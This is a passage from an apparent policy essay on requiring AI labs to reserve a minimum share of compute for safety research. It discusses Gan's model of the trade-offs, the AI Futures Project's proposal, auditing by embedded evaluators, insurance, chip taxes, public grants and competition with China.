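However, the delay hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research frees when it finishes. The table shows how much H falls for each unit of service customers lose, both if they can use those chips and if they can't.

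| Source of the extra safety compute | Customers can use all the freed chips | Customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, their share of compute eventually jumps to 95 percent. They then lose a lot by waiting, so it is better to take the safety compute from them now. If they can use none of the freed chips, they lose much less by waiting, and capability research should give up compute too. The better choice changes when customers' eventual share is 63.5 percent.

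Where the compute for safety should come from also depends on how the lab divides its compute at the start. Progress in the model rises with the square root of research compute, so a lab that already devotes much of its compute to capability research loses little speed when it gives up a percentage point. If capability research starts with more than about 64 percent of compute, it should give some up for safety regardless of how many chips customers could use later. Gan concludes that this applies to Anthropic, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 did not go to serving paying customers. Not all of that was research, though, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent. The same lower bound for 2025 was 62 percent, just below the threshold.

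The value customers place on extra service matters even more, and Gan chose that value rather than estimating it. If each additional chip is worth much less to customers than the one before, they gain little from the freed chips, and capability research should contribute. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, slowing capability research loses its advantage because the lab spends longer exposed to danger without learning much.

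If a rule set a minimum only for safety, a lab could take all the required compute from the share that serves customers and leave capability research untouched. Managers who expect large, predictable gains from scaling would probably do that. The AI Futures Project's proposal would prevent it by setting a separate minimum for customers.

### Safety work that also makes models more capable

Training on human feedback made models better behaved and more useful, so a regulator could reasonably count it as safety or capability research. Gan examines what happens when a regulator has to decide how to split compute between the two before knowing how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possible versions of safety research, which differ in how productive it is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, and whether it also advances capability.

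In the ten versions where safety work does not advance capability, the fixed shares do almost as well as the best option a fully informed regulator could choose from the same set. With the 11.5 percent limit on customers' losses, the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the regulator's choice. In the three versions where safety work does advance capability, it can be 5.9 points higher if customers can use all the freed chips.

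In this exercise, it is more valuable to learn whether safety research advances capability than to learn whether it is weak. When safety work speeds up capability, customers get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this would have required more safety work.

Risk can be high even when the errors are small. In one version, where safety research is weak, loses value as models improve and also advances capability, the same rule leaves a 98 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes the regulator can see how the lab uses every chip. A real lab with a quota to fill would have a reason to relabel capability research as safety research, and this is probably the strongest objection to a minimum share.

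The AI Futures Project relies on the publication requirement to deter labs from using their safety compute for capability research. A lab that did so would pay the full cost of the research and then have to give the results to its competitors. Such spillovers normally discourage labs from doing safety research, but under this rule they would discourage labs from misusing the compute. Auditors would mostly need to check that the lab had published the work, which is easier than judging what the work was for.

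A lab may avoid using its best models and code in experiments it must publish. The group would therefore let researchers keep some details secret, such as code that shows how a model is built, but would have auditors make sure that any progress in capability was disclosed. It would begin with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute, so that little would be lost even if labs spent all of it on capability, and raise it after seeing the results. Alternatively, auditors could judge the work themselves, estimate how much it had helped capability, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

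Reserving compute for safety does not ensure that a lab chooses well among genuine safety projects. Managers who prefer measurable returns could use the whole allocation to improve benchmark results and publish all of them. A minimum would protect safety research as a whole from losing compute to scaling, but exploratory research would need its own reserved share, or a group of researchers whose choices managers could not overrule.

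Reserved compute has an advantage over the rule the AI Futures Project would prefer in the long run, capping each lab's total risk at perhaps 1 percent a month. The group warns that such a cap may not reward long-term alignment research enough. A lab would meet the cap by reducing next month's risk, and research that takes three years to produce results wouldn't help the lab do so.

### Whether embedded evaluators could audit a share

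Someone has to check that a lab keeps to its minimum, and outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside two labs. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to its own employees', according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

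OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Anthropic already intends its evaluators to monitor how it allocates compute, but to verify the share reserved for safety, they would need records of what each large job was for. Gan quotes the company's statement that it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

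With those records, a few people could check whether a lab had met a minimum share. This is easier than estimating the exact share, because they only need to examine the jobs the lab claims as safety work. Suppose a lab claims 14.8 percent. The auditors pick 200 of the claimed jobs at random, with larger jobs more likely to be chosen, and decide that 40 are capability research. The true share is then probably between 11 and 13 percent, and the lab has missed its target. The auditors would also have to confirm the lab's total compute, which they could check against its contracts and electricity bills.

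Those 40 jobs are harder to judge than to find. Two competent evaluators might disagree about a third of them, and the lab would always know more about its own research than either evaluator did.

The publication terms should matter less. Competitors would learn almost nothing from a single percentage, so a lab has little legitimate reason to redact it. The lab might still redact the description of the disputed jobs, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence in METR's October report. The lab could agree in advance that the evaluators will always publish the percentage, the sample size and the number of disputed labels. A long delay would be more damaging than redaction, because if a lab's compute doubles every six months, a figure published six months late describes the lab when it had half as much compute. At OpenAI, the agreed scope would also have to include compute records.

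Keeping evaluators independent is a more serious problem. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator, whereas labs have so far chosen their own evaluators and negotiated the terms. OpenAI has also reportedly discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and either arrangement would create a conflict of interest if Goodfire audited OpenAI's safety spending.

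Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading lab to set the rules, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong. Amodei also wants governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes them as one of five elements of American legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI may build its successors.

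### Insurance, a tax on chips and public grants

Other policies would change how much safety research costs or earns a lab, without reserving a fixed share of compute for it. Trout, for example, proposes compulsory insurance. Insurers charge more when they expect more accidents, so a lab that reduced its risk could save money at its next renewal instead of waiting years for a benefit.

Trout favours a specialised insurer or a mutual, which the labs would own together. A mutual could also reduce spillovers by paying for shared research. Suppose five labs each expect to lose $200 million a year to accidents, and a research project costing $100 million would cut those losses by a quarter in the first year. No lab would pay for the project alone, because each would save only $50 million, but a mutual covering all five would save $250 million.

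Insurance has this effect only if the lab would otherwise have to pay for the harm. Amodei wants labs to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei on this point and agrees, but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

The largest risks are also the hardest to insure. If an insurer's policy pays at most $10 billion, an accident that costs $1 trillion affects the premium no more than one that costs $10 billion. Insurers, like managers, also have difficulty judging whether an alignment project has made a rare catastrophe less likely. Insurers would probably give discounts for security and monitoring, which they can inspect, but few for exploratory research.

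The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, raises the idea of taxing the chips used for AI to fund safety research. Gan mentions it as a question on the paper's last page. Collecting the tax wouldn't require anyone to separate safety from capability research, though spending the money would. A tax of about 4.4 percent on all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs would match the earlier rough estimate of its spending on safety compute. The rate on chips alone would have to be higher, because those costs also include electricity and other things. The tax would also make safety experiments more expensive, and hospitals and universities that buy the same chips would have to pay it unless the government exempted them.

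Public grants avoid that problem but tend to be small. Fist and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to be able to sign contracts directly with labs, for instance to subsidise compute for alignment teams. They recommend a total budget of at least $84 million a year for the centre. Anthropic alone spends that much on safety compute in less than six weeks, at the rate estimated earlier. A grant of this size could matter a great deal to researchers outside the labs, or to one exploratory team that can't get chips from its managers.

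A lab could also respond to a subsidy by spending less of its own money. If it had planned to spend 100 on safety compute and received 30 from the government, it could cut its own contribution to 70, and safety research would gain nothing. To prevent this, the contract would have to require the lab to keep up its own spending, and someone would have to audit that spending, much as they would audit a minimum share.

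### Too few projects or people

A minimum share could also waste compute if a lab doesn't have enough good safety projects or people to run them. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The amount of compute reserved also grows quickly when a lab is growing. If safety's share rose from 5 to 25 percent over 18 months while total compute doubled every six months, safety researchers would end up with 40 times as much compute as they started with, and no lab could train or hire experienced researchers at that rate.

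The AI Futures Project's proposal partly addresses this by raising the requirement gradually. It would also let labs meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations, which would help if a lab ran out of its own safety projects. AI agents could use much of the remaining compute, but then there would be too few people to check their results.

Gan's advice to do the safety work early depends on safety research being able to absorb the compute immediately. A lab that suddenly moved a third of its compute into safety might not be able to use it well, and British electricity companies had similar trouble spending their earmarked money. If safety research needs a year to build up its teams, the lab should hire and train people before the dangerous period begins. The pilots that the AI Futures Project wants now would give labs a reason to do that.

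### Losing ground to rivals

A lab that adopted a minimum share of compute for safety on its own could fall behind its competitors. A national rule would bind every lab in the country, which should remove most of this problem domestically. But it wouldn't bind labs in China, and opponents of a slowdown often argue that slowing down would let China win.

The size of the delay depends on where the compute comes from. If it is taken from serving customers, Gan's model shows no delay in capability, although a real lab would lose revenue that it could have spent on more chips. The AI Futures Project's full limits would cause a much longer delay. With only 5 percent of compute in capability research, Gan's formula for progress implies that the 18-month period would last about 33 months. The group expects published safety research to advance capability by as much as another 5 percent of compute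 would. On that assumption, the period would last about 28 months, a delay of ten.

The group estimates that Chinese labs are four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped completely, because much of the Chinese labs' progress comes from copying American models and methods. Slower American progress would therefore slow them, and the United States could speed up again if Chinese labs came close. A ten-month delay would fit within that year, but would leave little margin for error in the estimate. Amodei also hopes to coordinate with China while keeping export restrictions on advanced technology.

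Some labs already accept delays without a rule requiring them. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models until safety and security measures could keep up. This probably costs it sales. But Anthropic could continue its research during the pause, and could train its next model on chips that would have served a new one to customers. We would need figures on how Anthropic used its compute during the pause to know whether safety researchers received any of it.
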